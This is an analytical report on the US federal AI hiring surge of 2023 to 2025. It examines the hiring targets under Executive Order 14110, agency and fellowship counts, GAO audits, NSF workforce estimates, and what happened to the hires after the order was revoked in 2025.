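# Hiring targets and reported results of the US federal AI talent surge, 2023–2025

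## What the government promised, and whom it meant to hire

The AI talent surge was a drive to hire people with artificial intelligence skills into the US federal government. President Joe Biden launched it on October 30, 2023, as part of Executive Order 14110 on the safe development and use of AI, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The White House committed to 100 hires by summer 2024, and federal agencies reported plans for more than 500 further hires by the end of September 2025. What these figures mean depends a good deal on which jobs the government counted as AI jobs.

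### The order and the task force

Section 10.2 of Biden's order, which contains the hiring provisions, sets a series of deadlines but no hiring number (Federal Register, 2023). Within 45 days, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending and management, had to identify the mission areas that most needed AI staff, the kinds of people to recruit and the fastest ways to hire them. They chose three areas: using AI in government services, writing and enforcing rules for AI, and supporting research.

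Biden also wanted a task force within 45 days, to "accelerate and track" the hiring. The White House deputy chief of staff convened the AI and Tech Talent Task Force on November 17, 2023, according to *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines the executive branch for Congress. The task force met weekly at first and monthly from February 2024. The members tracking the surge came from the offices running it: the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central human resources agency; the technology arm of the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other agencies; the Presidential Personnel Office; and the councils of agencies' chief human capital, data and AI officers.

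The AI and Tech Talent Task Force had to give Biden a progress report within 180 days. It delivered the report, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), on April 26, a day early. Most of what the public learned about the hiring plans comes from that report.

### The ways in

Some recruits came through the tech talent programs, which hire technologists and place them with other agencies or lend them out for projects. GSA runs two of these programs. The Presidential Innovation Fellows program places senior people in agencies as advisers for a year, and the US Digital Corps hires people early in their careers for two years, after which they move into a permanent federal job. The US Digital Service, in the Executive Office of the President, hires senior technologists to repair public-facing services, and had more than 200 staff in spring 2024. GAO also lists xD, a Census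 Bureau team, among the surge's hiring pathways, though the task force left it out of its table of programs.

Everyone else came through agency hiring, in which departments advertised and filled their own jobs. Federal hiring is slow, and much of section 10.2 is meant to speed it up. Direct hire authority lets agencies skip the usual step of rating and ranking candidates. On December 29, 2023, OPM granted it across the government for AI-related work by IT specialists, computer scientists, computer engineers, and management and program analysts. The grant runs to the end of 2028 unless OPM ends it sooner. Biden had asked OPM to consider every grade of the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, and OPM covered grades 9 to 15. The task force's list of eligible jobs also includes data scientists and operations researchers. The task force estimated that about 30% of job announcements for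 AI work since the order had used direct hire authority. It highlighted the AI Corps at the Department of Homeland Security, which was using the authority to hire 50 technologists.

The same OPM memorandum also allowed agencies to make temporary excepted service appointments under Schedule A, according to Government Executive's *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI* (2024). The excepted service is the part of the federal workforce outside the usual competitive hiring rules. Agencies could use these appointments to staff the work that the order created. They could adjust the qualifications for a post and fill it for up to four years. A count of surge hires therefore mixes permanent employees with people hired for a fixed term.

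OPM also tried pooled hiring. In January 2024 it posted a single data scientist announcement for several agencies, after ten specialists from nine of them worked out which skills the job required. Any participating agency could hire candidates who passed without making them apply again. In February OPM reminded agencies of the bonuses, student loan repayments and special pay rates they could already offer. None of this closed the pay gap with industry, and the task force conceded that government "cannot match private sector compensation" for technical roles.

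### Who counted as an AI hire

The official category is "AI and AI-enabling roles". In its memorandum M-24-10 of March 28, 2024, titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, OMB defines it to include people in "positions and major duties whose contributions are important for successful and responsible AI outcomes".

Whether a hire counts depends on what the job contributes to AI work. The person needs no training in AI and doesn't have to spend a minimum share of working time on it. OMB's examples include machine learning engineers, statisticians and data engineers, but also attorneys, contracting officials, human resource specialists, designers and simply "managers". OMB's definition of AI is also broad. It excludes software that only follows rules written by people, but it sets no minimum technical complexity, so a small statistical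 model that learns from data qualifies.

The task force adopted the category and published its own recruiting list:

- data scientists, statisticians and computer scientists, to build models and test them
- software engineers, for the systems that train and deploy those models
- product managers, to develop ideas for new models and decide how to measure their success
- economists, sociologists and operations researchers, to study the effects on society
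- lawyers and specialists in privacy and civil rights
- program managers, to direct the rollout of AI products
- technical recruiters, to help agencies hire and keep the rest

This breadth later drew criticism, but there is a decent case for it, because much of the work Biden had ordered was governance. M-24-10 gave agencies until December 1, 2024 to put safeguards around AI that affects people's rights or safety, or stop using it. That work needs lawyers and program managers at least as much as engineers. But it is hard to tell from a total for the whole category how many of the people hired could build or audit a model.

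The task force rarely separated "AI-specific" from "AI-enabling" hires, but it did for the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the US Digital Corps. Together, these two programs expected to take on 114 technologists in 2024, of whom 35 were to be AI-specific and 51 AI-enabling. The other 28 were in neither group. About two in five of the 86 planned surge hires in these programs were therefore AI-specific. That ratio may not hold for agency hiring, for which the task force published no such split.

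Agencies were largely responsible for applying the definition. OMB asked each one to name an AI Talent Lead, who would track its AI hiring and send the data to OPM and OMB.

### The 100

The White House fact sheet announcing the launch of the surge in January 2024 described the new hiring authorities and the growing tech talent programs but gave no target. The White House gave one on March 28, the same day as M-24-10, in *Administration announces completion of 150-day actions*: "The Administration has committed to hire 100 AI professionals by Summer 2024". The commitment appears twice in the statement, both times with the aim of promoting the trustworthy and safe use of AI.

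That is a target, with a number, a rough date and someone responsible for meeting it. Washington Technology's *New White House policy mandates safeguards for federal AI use* (2024) put it under "new hiring goals". By GAO's audit in September, the wording had softened slightly: the Executive Office of the President "expects at least 100 new federal AI staff" by summer.

It is less clear which hires the 100 was meant to include. "AI professionals" is not the term that OMB defined that day, and the White House did not explain whether a lawyer or a recruiter would count. It also did not give a starting date, although the signing of the order is the natural choice.

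These gaps matter because agencies later reported more than 150 hires in AI and AI-enabling roles by March 31, three days after the commitment. If the White House meant the broad category, counted from October 2023, it had very probably reached its target before announcing it. A narrower reading would make the promise more demanding. The target of 100 may have come from the tech talent programs, which expected 94 hires between the order and the end of summer 2024, but neither the March statement nor the April report ties it to them.

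### The 500

The larger number first appeared in the task force's April report. The task force wrote that agencies "plan to hire over 500 additional AI or AI-enabling professionals" through fiscal year 2025, which ended on September 30, 2025. The report's table of hiring pathways shows how the task force arrived at the figure.

| Pathway | Planned hires, April 1 to August 31, 2024 | Planned hires, September 1, 2024 to September 30, 2025 |
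|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service | 7 | to be determined |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 13 | to be determined |
| US Digital Corps | 52 | to be determined |
| Agency hiring | no figure | 500+ |
| Total | 72+ | 500+ |

The 500 includes only agency hiring, because the tech talent programs had not yet set their numbers for the later period. According to a note under the table, the agencies reported their own figures, so the total is a sum of what each agency said it intended to do. The task force did not publish each agency's figure, so outsiders could not check later which departments had followed through.

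The period for the 500 hires is also a little uncertain. The table lists them under the thirteen months from September 2024, but the sentence in the text could cover everything from April 2024 onward. Nextgov/FCW's *Here's how the government's AI and tech hiring surge is going so far* (2024) placed the hires in fiscal year 2025, while Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce by 2025* (2024) placed them between "now" and the end of that year.

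Both outlets also presented the plan as something closer to a goal. Nextgov/FCW reported that civilian agencies were "aiming to hire 500 feds with AI expertise". The Federal News Network headline departed further from the plan by presenting the White House as the one hiring and everyone in the category as an "AI expert".

No official text from the period seems to present the 500 as a White House promise. Biden's order contains no hiring number, and M-24-10 asks agencies to project their AI workforce needs without setting a quota. In its March 28 statement, the White House committed itself only to the 100. The task force wrote "plan to hire" in the text of its April report and "Planned Hires" in the column heading, and its cover letter to Biden promised only that agencies and tech talent programs would hire "hundreds by summer 2024". The 500 is therefore a fairer test of whether agencies carried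 out their plans than of whether the White House kept a promise.

The agencies did not think 500 would be enough, either. They told the task force that they required over 350 more professionals to meet current needs. Nextgov/FCW took this to mean 350 on top of the planned 500, which is the most natural reading. On that reading, the agencies' stated need was at least 850 people, and their plans covered roughly three-fifths of it. The task force's own survey supports this, though it was small. More than half of its 161 respondents, who came from 36 agencies, thought their organization lacked the right positions to build, manage or buy AI.

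In its first recommendation, the task force called on Congress to fund AI talent, and it pointed to requests in Biden's budget for fiscal year 2025: $20 million for AI and tech talent at the US Digital Service, $8 million to hire AI and AI-enabling staff for digital service teams at eleven agencies, and smaller sums for recruiting and fellowships. It did not say how many of the 500 hires depended on this funding.

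### The Defense Department's separate plans

The 500 figure excludes the Defense Department, the largest employer in the federal government. In the note under its table, the task force wrote that the department was planning to hire over 2,500 people in AI and AI-enabling roles "by FY24" and over 9,000 "by FY25". Including Defense would bring the total for planned agency hiring into the thousands, and the civilian agencies would make up only a small share of it.

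The task force's wording leaves the Defense figures ambiguous. "By FY25" could mean a running total of 9,000 or 9,000 new hires in that year alone. Federal News Network and Nextgov/FCW both chose the second reading, which would put the two-year total above 11,500.

It is also somewhat unclear what the department was counting. In December 2023, GAO reported that Defense had begun to identify its AI workforce but had no timeline for finishing and had put nobody in charge of doing so. GAO recommended that the department fix both problems and reconcile its conflicting workforce plans. Defense partially agreed, but as of August 2024, four months after the task force published the 2,500 and 9,000 figures, the department had not carried out any of the recommendations.

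## The administration's own counts, in total and by agency

The Biden administration published four totals for the AI talent surge, all of them in 2024.

| Published | Publisher | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 26 | AI and Tech Talent Task Force | 150+ by March 31, or 172+ with the tech talent programs | People in "AI and AI-enabling roles" |
| July 26 | White House | Over 200 | "Hires" |
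| October 30 | White House | Over 250 | "AI practitioners" hired |
| November 12 | OPM | Over 250 | "AI practitioners" onboarded |

All four figures are minimums, so "over 200" could mean 201 or 249. The White House gave the July figure in a nine-month update on Biden's order and the October figure in an anniversary fact sheet, *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). Two weeks later, OPM (2024) repeated the October figure in a summary of its own work under the order.

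No official seems to have given a later total before Biden left office in January 2025. The other published figures are lower. GovCIO Media's *Federal AI Chiefs Laud Hiring Authorities in Search for AI Talent* reports that Olivia Zhu, an AI policy official at the White House, told a conference that the government had hired over 200 "AI technologists". In spring 2025 Brian Bennett, writing for *TIME*, still put the number at more than 200.

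The administration's labels for the hires became more technical as the total grew. In April the task force counted anyone in an AI or AI-enabling role, which could include a lawyer or a recruiter. By October the White House called the hires "AI practitioners", a term it did not define. It probably meant the same broad group, since it credited both totals to the same surge. If it meant a narrower group, the April and October figures aren't comparable.

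It is also unclear whether the totals include Defense Department hires. In July the White House wrote that the hires served "both national security and non-national security missions", so some of them may have worked there. But the totals can't include anything close to the more than 2,500 people the department had planned to hire by fiscal year 2024.

### The April breakdown

Of the four publications, only the task force's April report breaks the total down by hiring pathway. Its figures for the first ten months of the surge add up as follows.

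| Pathway | Hires, October 30, 2023 to March 31, 2024 | Planned hires, April 1 to August 31, 2024 | Expected total by August 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 21 | 13 | 34 |
| US Digital Corps | 0 | 52 | 52 |
| Tech talent programs together | 22 | 72 | 94 |
| Agency hiring | 150+ | no figure | 150+ |
| All pathways | 172+ | 72+ | 244+ |

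The 94 in the third column of figures includes the 22 people the programs had already hired. The task force caused some confusion by writing that the programs were "on track to bring in 94 by the summer". Nextgov/FCW correctly read the number as a total running from the previous fall to the end of the summer, but FedManager's *“Unprecedented” Interest in Federal AI Jobs; AI Competency Model Released* reported "another 94 on track to be hired by the summer". Adding the 94 to the 150 agency hires gives the correct total of 244. Adding it to the 172 counts 22 people twice, because the 172 already includes them.

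The programs also seem to have applied the official category differently. The task force counted all 21 Innovation Fellows hired by the end of March. They are almost certainly the cohort GSA announced on March 25 in *New cohorts of Presidential Innovation Fellows will focus on high-impact priorities, AI*. GSA described that cohort as having "a broader technology focus" and promised a second one, devoted to AI, for the summer. One of the 21 was a user experience strategist who would work on national nutrition programs. A few months later, a GSA recruiting post described the same cohort as "already supporting AI projects".

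The US Digital Service appears to have counted AI hires more strictly than the fellowship. The task force credited it with 23 new technologists but listed only one AI hire for it in the table. The task force did not say when the 23 had joined, so the comparison is rough. Still, if the Digital Service had counted its recruits the way the fellowship apparently did, the April total would have been closer to 200. Leaving out the March fellows would instead have lowered the total to about 150.

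### What the tech talent programs delivered

By the end of the summer, both GSA programs had brought in somewhat fewer people than the task force had expected.

The AI cohort of Innovation Fellows started in June with 11 members rather than the planned 13, according to GSA's *Presidential Innovation Fellows launches first cohort focused exclusively on Artificial Intelligence*. On August 13, GSA (2024) welcomed 70 new Digital Corps fellows, ten fewer than planned. It expected "more than 40" of them to work on AI-related projects, while the task force had planned for 52 in AI and AI-enabling roles. The two categories may differ slightly, and GSA had still promised more than 50 AI and AI-enabling fellows for August in its recruiting post. But the simplest explanation is that a smaller cohort included fewer AI fellows.

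The task force expected the Digital Service to hire the remaining AI specialists by May 1, but the later White House totals don't show whether it did.

The two cohorts of Innovation Fellows total 32 people. If "more than 40" means 41 to 49, and the Digital Service ended up with one to eight AI hires, the programs brought in roughly 74 to 89 people, which is 5 to 20 short of the 94.

GSA sometimes used a larger number, about 120 fellows in AI and AI-enabling roles. It comes from the task force's estimate that 122 such fellows would be serving at once. That estimate included 36 fellows who had joined before 2024 and 86 who were expected to join that year, so it doesn't measure how many people the surge brought in.

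### The Homeland Security AI Corps

The Department of Homeland Security is the only department whose surge hiring outsiders could follow through the year. In February 2024 it launched the AI Corps, a central team that would lend AI specialists to its branches. It aimed to hire 50 people in 2024, according to the Performance.gov team's *Hiring Tech Talent to Promote Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2024).

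The Department of Homeland Security announced its first ten hires on June 25, in *DHS Hires First 10 Experts in “AI Corps” Recruiting Sprint*. The next day its chief AI officer, Eric Hysen (2024), told a House committee in *Finding 500,000* that only seven people had started work and another 19 were going through onboarding. Presumably three of the ten had accepted jobs but not yet started.

The gap is small, but it matters for the national totals. On the same day, the AI Corps could truthfully have reported 7, 10 or perhaps 26 recruits, depending on whether it counted people who had started work, announced hires or everyone in the hiring pipeline. The White House and OPM both gave a figure of over 250, but the White House wrote "hired" in October and OPM wrote "onboarding" in November. Neither explained at what point it counted someone as a recruit.

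The department had 15 AI Corps members by late July, according to Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far*. In its October fact sheet, the White House put the number at over 30, roughly three-fifths of the planned posts, with two months of the year left. At its July-to-October pace, the AI Corps would have finished 2024 with about 40 members.

Hysen told the committee that the department had received over 6,000 applications, more than a hundred for every post, so a lack of interest wasn't the problem. Hysen also said that security vetting sometimes determines how quickly new people can start in the department's cybersecurity jobs. That may well have applied to the AI Corps too.

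The first ten members of the DHS AI Corps had backgrounds in machine learning, data science, software engineering and product management. Several had worked at large technology or consulting firms, including Google and McKinsey, and some came from within government, including the Defense Department and the US Naval Observatory, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS hires initial cohort of 10 to join its AI Corps* (2024). A specialist who moves from Defense to Homeland Security adds to the AI Corps but not to the total federal workforce. The White House claimed over 250 hires "into the Federal government" without saying whether it had excluded such transfers.

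### The other agencies

Little public information is available for the rest of the government. The task force reported that over 15 agencies had brought in at least one AI or AI-enabling employee by April 2024. It did not name them or give a figure for any of them, including large employers such as Veterans Affairs, Energy and Commerce.

If "over 15" agencies means 16 to 19, at least one of them must have hired eight or more people by the end of March, because there were more than 150 hires in total. No AI Corps member seems to have started by then, so another agency, or another part of Homeland Security, probably made a sizable number of hires that nobody publicized.

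The Innovation Fellows are the exception, because GSA listed each fellow's placement. Across the two 2024 cohorts, the Department of Health and Human Services received five fellows, including those at its disease control and Medicare agencies. Agriculture and Energy received four each, and Justice three. Defense received two, so the surge totals probably include at least a few people working there. Veterans Affairs received one and Commerce none. But these 32 people make up only about an eighth of the October total, and their placements cover only one small program. Agencies could also have hired AI staff themselves.

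GSA wrote that the 70 Digital Corps fellows would work at 19 agencies. It named some of the agencies, such as the Internal Revenue Service and the US Geological Survey, but did not publish the number of fellows at each.

The agencies also probably could not have produced comparable numbers. They reported their own hires, and OPM's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of its workforce reviews at 24 agencies, describes most of them as still identifying the AI talent they already had. Six agencies had included AI in their workforce planning, ten were in the process, and the other eight had not. An agency with a careful definition and a good tracking system might easily have reported fewer hires than one that counted generously.

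The task force credited a fall 2023 Tech to Gov career fair with over 100 hires. At the fair, 32 federal agencies advertised about 100 jobs in technology generally, and the task force didn't say how many of the people hired were also counted in the 150. For later fairs, OPM published attendance and the number of conversations between agencies and candidates, but not the number of hires.

Homeland Security therefore has the largest identifiable intake, at over 30 people. Whether it hired more than any other agency is unknown, because its AI Corps made up about an eighth of the October total and most of the remaining hires are not attributed to a department.

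### Testing the target of 100

If the target of 100 counted every surge hire since October 2023, the administration had almost certainly met the target before announcing it on March 28, 2024. If fewer than 100 people had been hired by that day, agencies and programs would have had to make more than 70 of the 172 hires in the last three days of March.

The wording of the promise supports this reading. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy to Advance Governance* (2024) describes the 100 as "part of the National AI Talent Surge created by Executive Order 14110", and the surge was never limited to the tech talent programs. The officials who wrote the promise may not yet have seen the agencies' numbers, which the task force published a month later.

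The White House may instead have meant the target to cover only the tech talent programs, an inference from the programs' forecast of 94 hires. In that case, it probably missed the target, since the programs' own announcements suggest between 74 and 89 AI hires.

The promise could also mean 100 further hires from the day of the announcement, and the official totals don't show whether that target was met. The reported totals rose by about 28 from the end of March to late July, and by about 78 from the end of March to the end of October. Each total is a minimum, so the true increase could have been larger, but nothing the administration published shows 100 new people arriving between March and the end of summer.

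### Testing the 500

Progress toward the second number depends on whether the 500 included the people whom the government had already hired.

In July 2024, Federal News Network reported that the administration was "nearly halfway" to its goal of 500 hires, which makes sense only if the 200 hires to date counted toward that goal. Even then, 200 is 40% of 500. The outlet attributed the claim to the administration, but the White House had not mentioned the 500 goal in that month's fact sheet. In an April article, the outlet had treated all 500 as hires still to come.

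If 500 was the target for the whole surge, hiring was going well. Agencies had reached half that number by October 30, 2024, after one year, and had eleven months left to hire the rest.

The task force, however, had described the 500 as additional hires, and so did Government Executive's *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts*. On this reading, the government expected to add them to the 244 hires due by the end of August, for a total of at least 744 by September 2025. The October count was about a third of that.

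Brookings' commentary *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) cites 750 projected hires by September 2025. A later Brookings study, *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), splits the projection into around 250 people by summer 2024 and 500 more over the following year. The 250 is the task force's April forecast of 244, rounded up, and is separate from the "over 250" that the White House reported in October.

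Even a third overstates progress toward the target of 500, which covered only agency hiring. Most of the people in the October total were hired by agencies before April or came through the tech talent programs. Officials never published the number of agency hires after March, but the other figures allow a rough estimate.

The AI Corps sets the lower bound for agency hiring between April and October at just over 30. The upper bound assumes that "over 250" meant 299, the most it could plausibly mean, which is 127 more than the 172 hires at the end of March. At least 52 of those 127 were Innovation Fellows and Digital Corps fellows, which leaves at most 75 agency hires. Agencies would then have made between 6% and 15% of the 500 hires, even counting from April. If the 500 covered only hires from September 2024 onward, the share was smaller.

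The same calculation leaves at most about 45 hires over seven months for all agencies outside the AI Corps combined, after more than 150 in the first five months. Such a sharp slowdown would be surprising, given that agencies had new hiring powers and plenty of applicants. Agencies may have filled their most urgent posts first, or their early counts may have included people they were already planning to hire. The White House may also have used a narrower category by October, or subtracted people who had left. The published totals are not detailed enough to distinguish between these explanations.

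## What audits, workforce estimates and job postings show

Nobody outside the administration could check the number of hires, because the AI and Tech Talent Task Force published only a total of what agencies had reported. No named critic seems to have disputed the totals. The objections on record are about definitions and missing data, and most came from auditors examining the government's wider management of AI. Outside estimates of the AI workforce and of job postings can't confirm the count, but they give some idea of how large 250 hires is.

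### Why the hires were hard to check

Congress had already asked for much of the information needed to check the surge's results. The AI in Government Act of 2020 gave OPM until July 2022 to identify the skills that AI jobs require, create or update a job series for AI work, estimate how many AI employees each agency had, and forecast how many each would need in two and five years. (A job series is the code under which the government classifies a type of work, such as 2210 for IT management.) OPM's Veronica Hinton later set out these tasks for agencies in *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance*.

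Two estimates of the federal AI workforce, one from before the surge and one from a year later, would have shown roughly how much it had grown. But in December 2023 GAO reported that OPM had finished only the first task, the list of skills. OPM replied in writing that it had since completed the estimate and the forecast, though it gave GAO no documents to prove this.

GAO later accepted that OPM had done the work. As of May 2024, GAO still listed its recommendation as open because OPM had not created or updated a job series. OPM doesn't appear to have published the estimate, so outsiders can't use it as a baseline.

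OPM refused to create a single AI job series because it considered one "not conducive to individual agency needs and missions", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue*. It planned a guide to classifying AI work instead. Government Executive (2024) reported that an OPM study had found people doing AI work in various job series, which is a fair argument against putting them all under one code. However, researchers can't use job series to identify AI staff in federal personnel data, as they can with accountants or nurses.

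Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, praised OPM for speeding up AI hiring but criticized its "puzzling delays and lack of transparency" over the act. He told Nextgov/FCW that the talent surge "could turn into 'talent blip'" without a forecast and a job series. His concern was planning, not a hiring total, which the task force had probably not published yet.

OMB issued its final definition of AI and AI-enabling roles on March 28, 2024, three days before the period covered by the first count ended. OPM's classification guidance followed on April 29, three days after the task force published that count. Agencies had seen a draft of OMB's memorandum in November 2023, but they made most of the first 150 hires before either document was final. Some agencies probably decided afterwards which hires qualified. GAO had warned in December 2023 that, without OPM's guidance, agencies would likely end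 up with "inconsistent practices for determining and increasing AI expertise".

The Defense Department had a similar problem on a larger scale. GAO had also urged it to finish identifying its AI workforce. The department had written descriptions of AI work roles but had not yet attached them to jobs in its personnel systems. In August 2024 it sent GAO a plan to code the roles by September 2026 and finish the related guidance by March 2027, and said it would need more money.

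As of September 2025, the department had given GAO no further information. GAO listed two of its three recommendations as open and the third, on making the department's workforce plans consistent, as partially addressed. The period for which Defense had planned more than 9,000 people in AI and AI-enabling roles ended that same month, with fiscal year 2025. The department had therefore scheduled the labeling of its AI jobs for a year after it was supposed to have filled them. It may have kept another tally, but it's hard to see how that tally could have been reliable.

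### What GAO checked in September 2024

GAO later audited 13 of the requirements on AI management and talent in Biden's order and judged all 13 fully implemented. It reviewed agencies' documents and interviewed officials, but did not check the hiring itself.

None of the 13 requirements set a number of hires. Under the closest one, the tech talent programs, OPM and others had to develop and begin carrying out recruitment plans. GAO accepted their initial plans as sufficient. It also noted that a new jobs page, AI.gov/apply, had directed about 2,300 applications to four programs by February 2024.

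GAO did not verify any hires. It repeated OMB's statement that agencies had hired over 150 people and described no test of that figure, such as comparing a sample of job descriptions with the official definition. It also repeated the mistake of treating all 94 expected tech talent hires as still to come. GAO seems to have passed on the numbers largely as it received them, which isn't a flaw in the audit because hiring totals were outside its scope. The audit's perfect score is evidence that officials set up the hiring effort on time, but it doesn't measure how many people joined.

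A December 2023 GAO audit provides some evidence of how reliable agencies' own AI data are. GAO reviewed the lists of AI uses that 20 agencies had compiled, and only five agencies had provided comprehensive information for every use. The other 15 lists had gaps or errors, and two of them included systems that the agencies later decided weren't AI.

People are easier to count than uses of software, so I would not carry that error rate over to the hiring totals.

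 But agencies had to decide what qualified as AI in both cases, and for the hires they were applying a looser definition.

### How 250 hires compares with the existing workforce

The best public estimate of the federal AI workforce comes from a National Science Foundation (NSF) study of whether to offer scholarships to AI students who agreed to work for the government. All its data predate Biden's order, so they describe the workforce before the surge.

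NSF estimated the number of AI workers from job announcements because it couldn't count them directly. For each job series, it found the share of announcements since January 2022 that contained an AI or machine learning keyword, and multiplied that share by the number of people employed in the series in March 2023. For example, NSF estimated that 1,287 of the government's 93,377 IT management staff were AI workers, which implies that about 1.4% of the announcements in that series mentioned AI. The estimates for all the series added up to 7,434 civilian AI workers.

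NSF then repeated the calculation with longer lists of keywords.

| Keywords searched for | Estimated civilian workers | Share of the civilian workforce | 250 hires as a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | 7,434 | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| The above, plus data and analytics | 28,595 | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| The above, plus software and computing | 62,734 | 2.9% | 0.4% |

The estimate grows more than eightfold as the definition of an AI worker widens, although every row covers the same workforce. The effect is strongest in jobs that are only partly technical. Among 88,348 management and program analysts, one of the groups OPM opened to direct hiring for AI work, NSF's estimate rises from 291 to 3,355 when data keywords are included. Even among the government's 322 data scientists, fewer than half qualify as AI workers under the narrowest definition, while nearly all do under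 the next one.

So the surge added between 0.4% and 3.4% to the relevant workforce, before subtracting anyone who left. The higher figure is probably an overestimate, because it compares the narrowest estimate of existing staff with a hiring total that could include lawyers and recruiters whose job announcements never mentioned machine learning.

NSF's figures are rough. Its keyword lists probably missed some relevant jobs, which would make the estimates too low. Its data also left out most excepted service positions, the type OPM later authorized for temporary AI staff. The method assumes that existing employees resemble the people agencies are advertising for. If new jobs involve more AI than old ones, as seems likely, the estimates are too high.

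In NSF's moderate scenario, the AI workforce grows by 17.6% over five years, which would add about 260 people a year to a workforce of 7,434 civilians. The surge's first-year total would roughly match that growth only if nobody left. Allowing for departures, NSF expected agencies to need 730 to 1,100 new AI workers in 2028 in that scenario, and 2,300 to 3,400 if the workforce doubled in five years.

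### What job postings add

NSF found roughly 1,000 federal AI job postings per year before the executive order, but Brookings found only 184 in 2021 and 318 in 2024.

Much of the gap between the NSF and Brookings counts probably comes from the kinds of jobs each covered. NSF searched announcements for every kind of federal job, while Brookings counted only technical listings that explicitly mention AI capabilities. In NSF's workforce estimate, the six main computing, data and statistics series account for only about 40% of AI workers. If postings follow the same pattern, around 400 of NSF's 1,000 would be in those series, not far from Brookings' 318. The two counts also cover different years and may have used different search terms.

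Brookings attributes the increase from 184 to 318 to the hiring surge, which may be partly right. But the increase is measured from 2021, two years before Biden's order, and Brookings also describes a steady rise since 2016, so some of the increase would presumably have happened anyway.

Several agencies told OPM that they were adding AI language to job postings and position descriptions. Michael Boyce, director of the Homeland Security AI Corps, urged agencies to stop advertising AI jobs under the title "IT specialist", according to GovCIO Media. His own team's latest posting was for an "artificial intelligence technology expert". If other agencies followed his advice, the number of AI postings could rise without any change in whom they hired.

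The number of job postings doesn't show how many people were hired. An agency may advertise a job and hire nobody, or hire several people from one announcement, as OPM's pooled data scientist posting allowed. Some excepted service jobs never appear on the government's main jobs site.

The task force estimated that about 30% of AI announcements since the order used direct hire authority, which is fairly close to what Brookings found in job postings. Nearly 33% of AI-specific postings used expedited hiring, compared with 17% of other technical postings, although Brookings' category of expedited hiring may be broader than direct hire authority. If the 33% also covers earlier years, agencies may have been hiring AI staff this way at a similar rate before the order.

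The bigger problem is the lack of a baseline for AI hiring before the surge. If one in four of the 1,000 yearly postings NSF found led to a hire, agencies were already hiring about 250 AI workers a year, as many as the White House reported for the surge's first year. The real ratio is unknown and the two counts use different definitions, so the reported total of 250 could reflect a large increase in hiring or none.

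The task force reported that applications rose by about 288% over earlier periods, but it published no such comparison for hires. At least some of the hires it counted would probably have joined anyway, because the Presidential Innovation Fellows program had been recruiting for an AI track since March 2020.

### Who should count as an AI hire

There is a reasonable case for defining AI talent broadly. Contractors helped develop 72% of the fully deployed AI systems for which agencies gave details in 2025, according to Brookings. A contracting officer who knows what to ask a vendor may affect more of those systems than an engineer who builds one. NSF also expected agencies to need people who combine AI skills with expertise in policy, governance or ethics. When GAO asked which skills were the highest priority, the White House science office listed managing and recruiting an AI workforce alongside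 building and auditing models.

Such a broad category works reasonably well as a guide to recruiting but much less well as a unit of measurement, because a single total shows little about the scarcest skills. NSF projected that federal demand for AI staff with master's degrees and doctorates would far exceed the number of graduates entering government in 2028. An agency that hired five lawyers and a recruiter would add six to the surge total without narrowing that gap. A broad category also gives agencies more room to relabel hires they were making anyway, and outsiders could not tell if they did.

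The task force could have avoided most of this by reporting AI-specific and AI-enabling hires separately. It published that split only for the two GSA fellowship programs, where 35 of the 86 planned hires (41%) were AI-specific.

Applying that ratio to the whole surge gives just over 80 AI-specific hires among the "over 200" reported in late July 2024, about 99 among the 244 people the task force expected by the end of August, and a little more than 100 among the "over 250" reported in October. On the narrow definition, the administration would have fallen short of its target of 100 in July and only just reached it by the fall, although it was already well past 100 in July on the broad definition.

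These are only illustrations. The true share could be higher in a team like the AI Corps, whose first members were mostly technical, and lower in agencies that were hiring lawyers and program managers to carry out OMB's rules.

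## What happened to the hires and the 500 target in 2025

Brookings notes that President Trump's first action on AI after returning to office in January 2025 was to revoke Biden's order. Agencies then had about eight months left to make the 500 hires they had planned. No official seems to have reported on the plan again, even to cancel it. When Brookings described the surge in April 2026, more than six months after the 500 hires were due, it still relied on the task force's April 2024 forecast.

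Trump's January 2025 freeze on most federal hiring was probably a bigger obstacle to recruiting AI staff than the revocation, which didn't stop agencies from hiring them. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), for example, had direct hire authority for data scientists, which had helped it recruit people with AI skills. An official says in GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) that the IRS can't use that authority during the freeze, which was still in place there in March 2026. A government-wide rule also limited agencies to one hire for every four people who left. In April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10, the memorandum that had asked agencies to track their AI hiring.

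The 500 target lapsed without a final count. Agencies might well have missed it anyway, since they appear to have hired slowly after March 2024.

### The TIME account

Much of what the public knows about the fate of the hires comes from one article, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025), published on April 28, 2025. Citing "multiple former federal officials", Bennett reported that the new administration had quickly pushed out most of the 200-plus people hired in the surge. One of those officials, Angelica Quirarte, had joined the government in early 2024 and helped hire about 250 AI experts in less than a year. She estimated that about 10% of those hires, or roughly 25 people, were still in the federal government.

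This testimony comes from people who had left the government, and the three whom Bennett names had all worked under Biden. Quirarte probably knew many of the hires, so her estimate deserves some weight. But she resigned 23 days into the new administration, around February 12, just before the main push to dismiss recent hires. She must have learned about many of the later departures secondhand, and Bennett doesn't explain how she reached 10%. The White House and OMB did not respond to his requests for comment, so there is no official figure to compare with hers.

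A year later, Brookings was more cautious. Even after interviewing current and former technologists at eight agencies, it said it was "unclear" how many of the new AI hires the government had lost because they were easier to remove.

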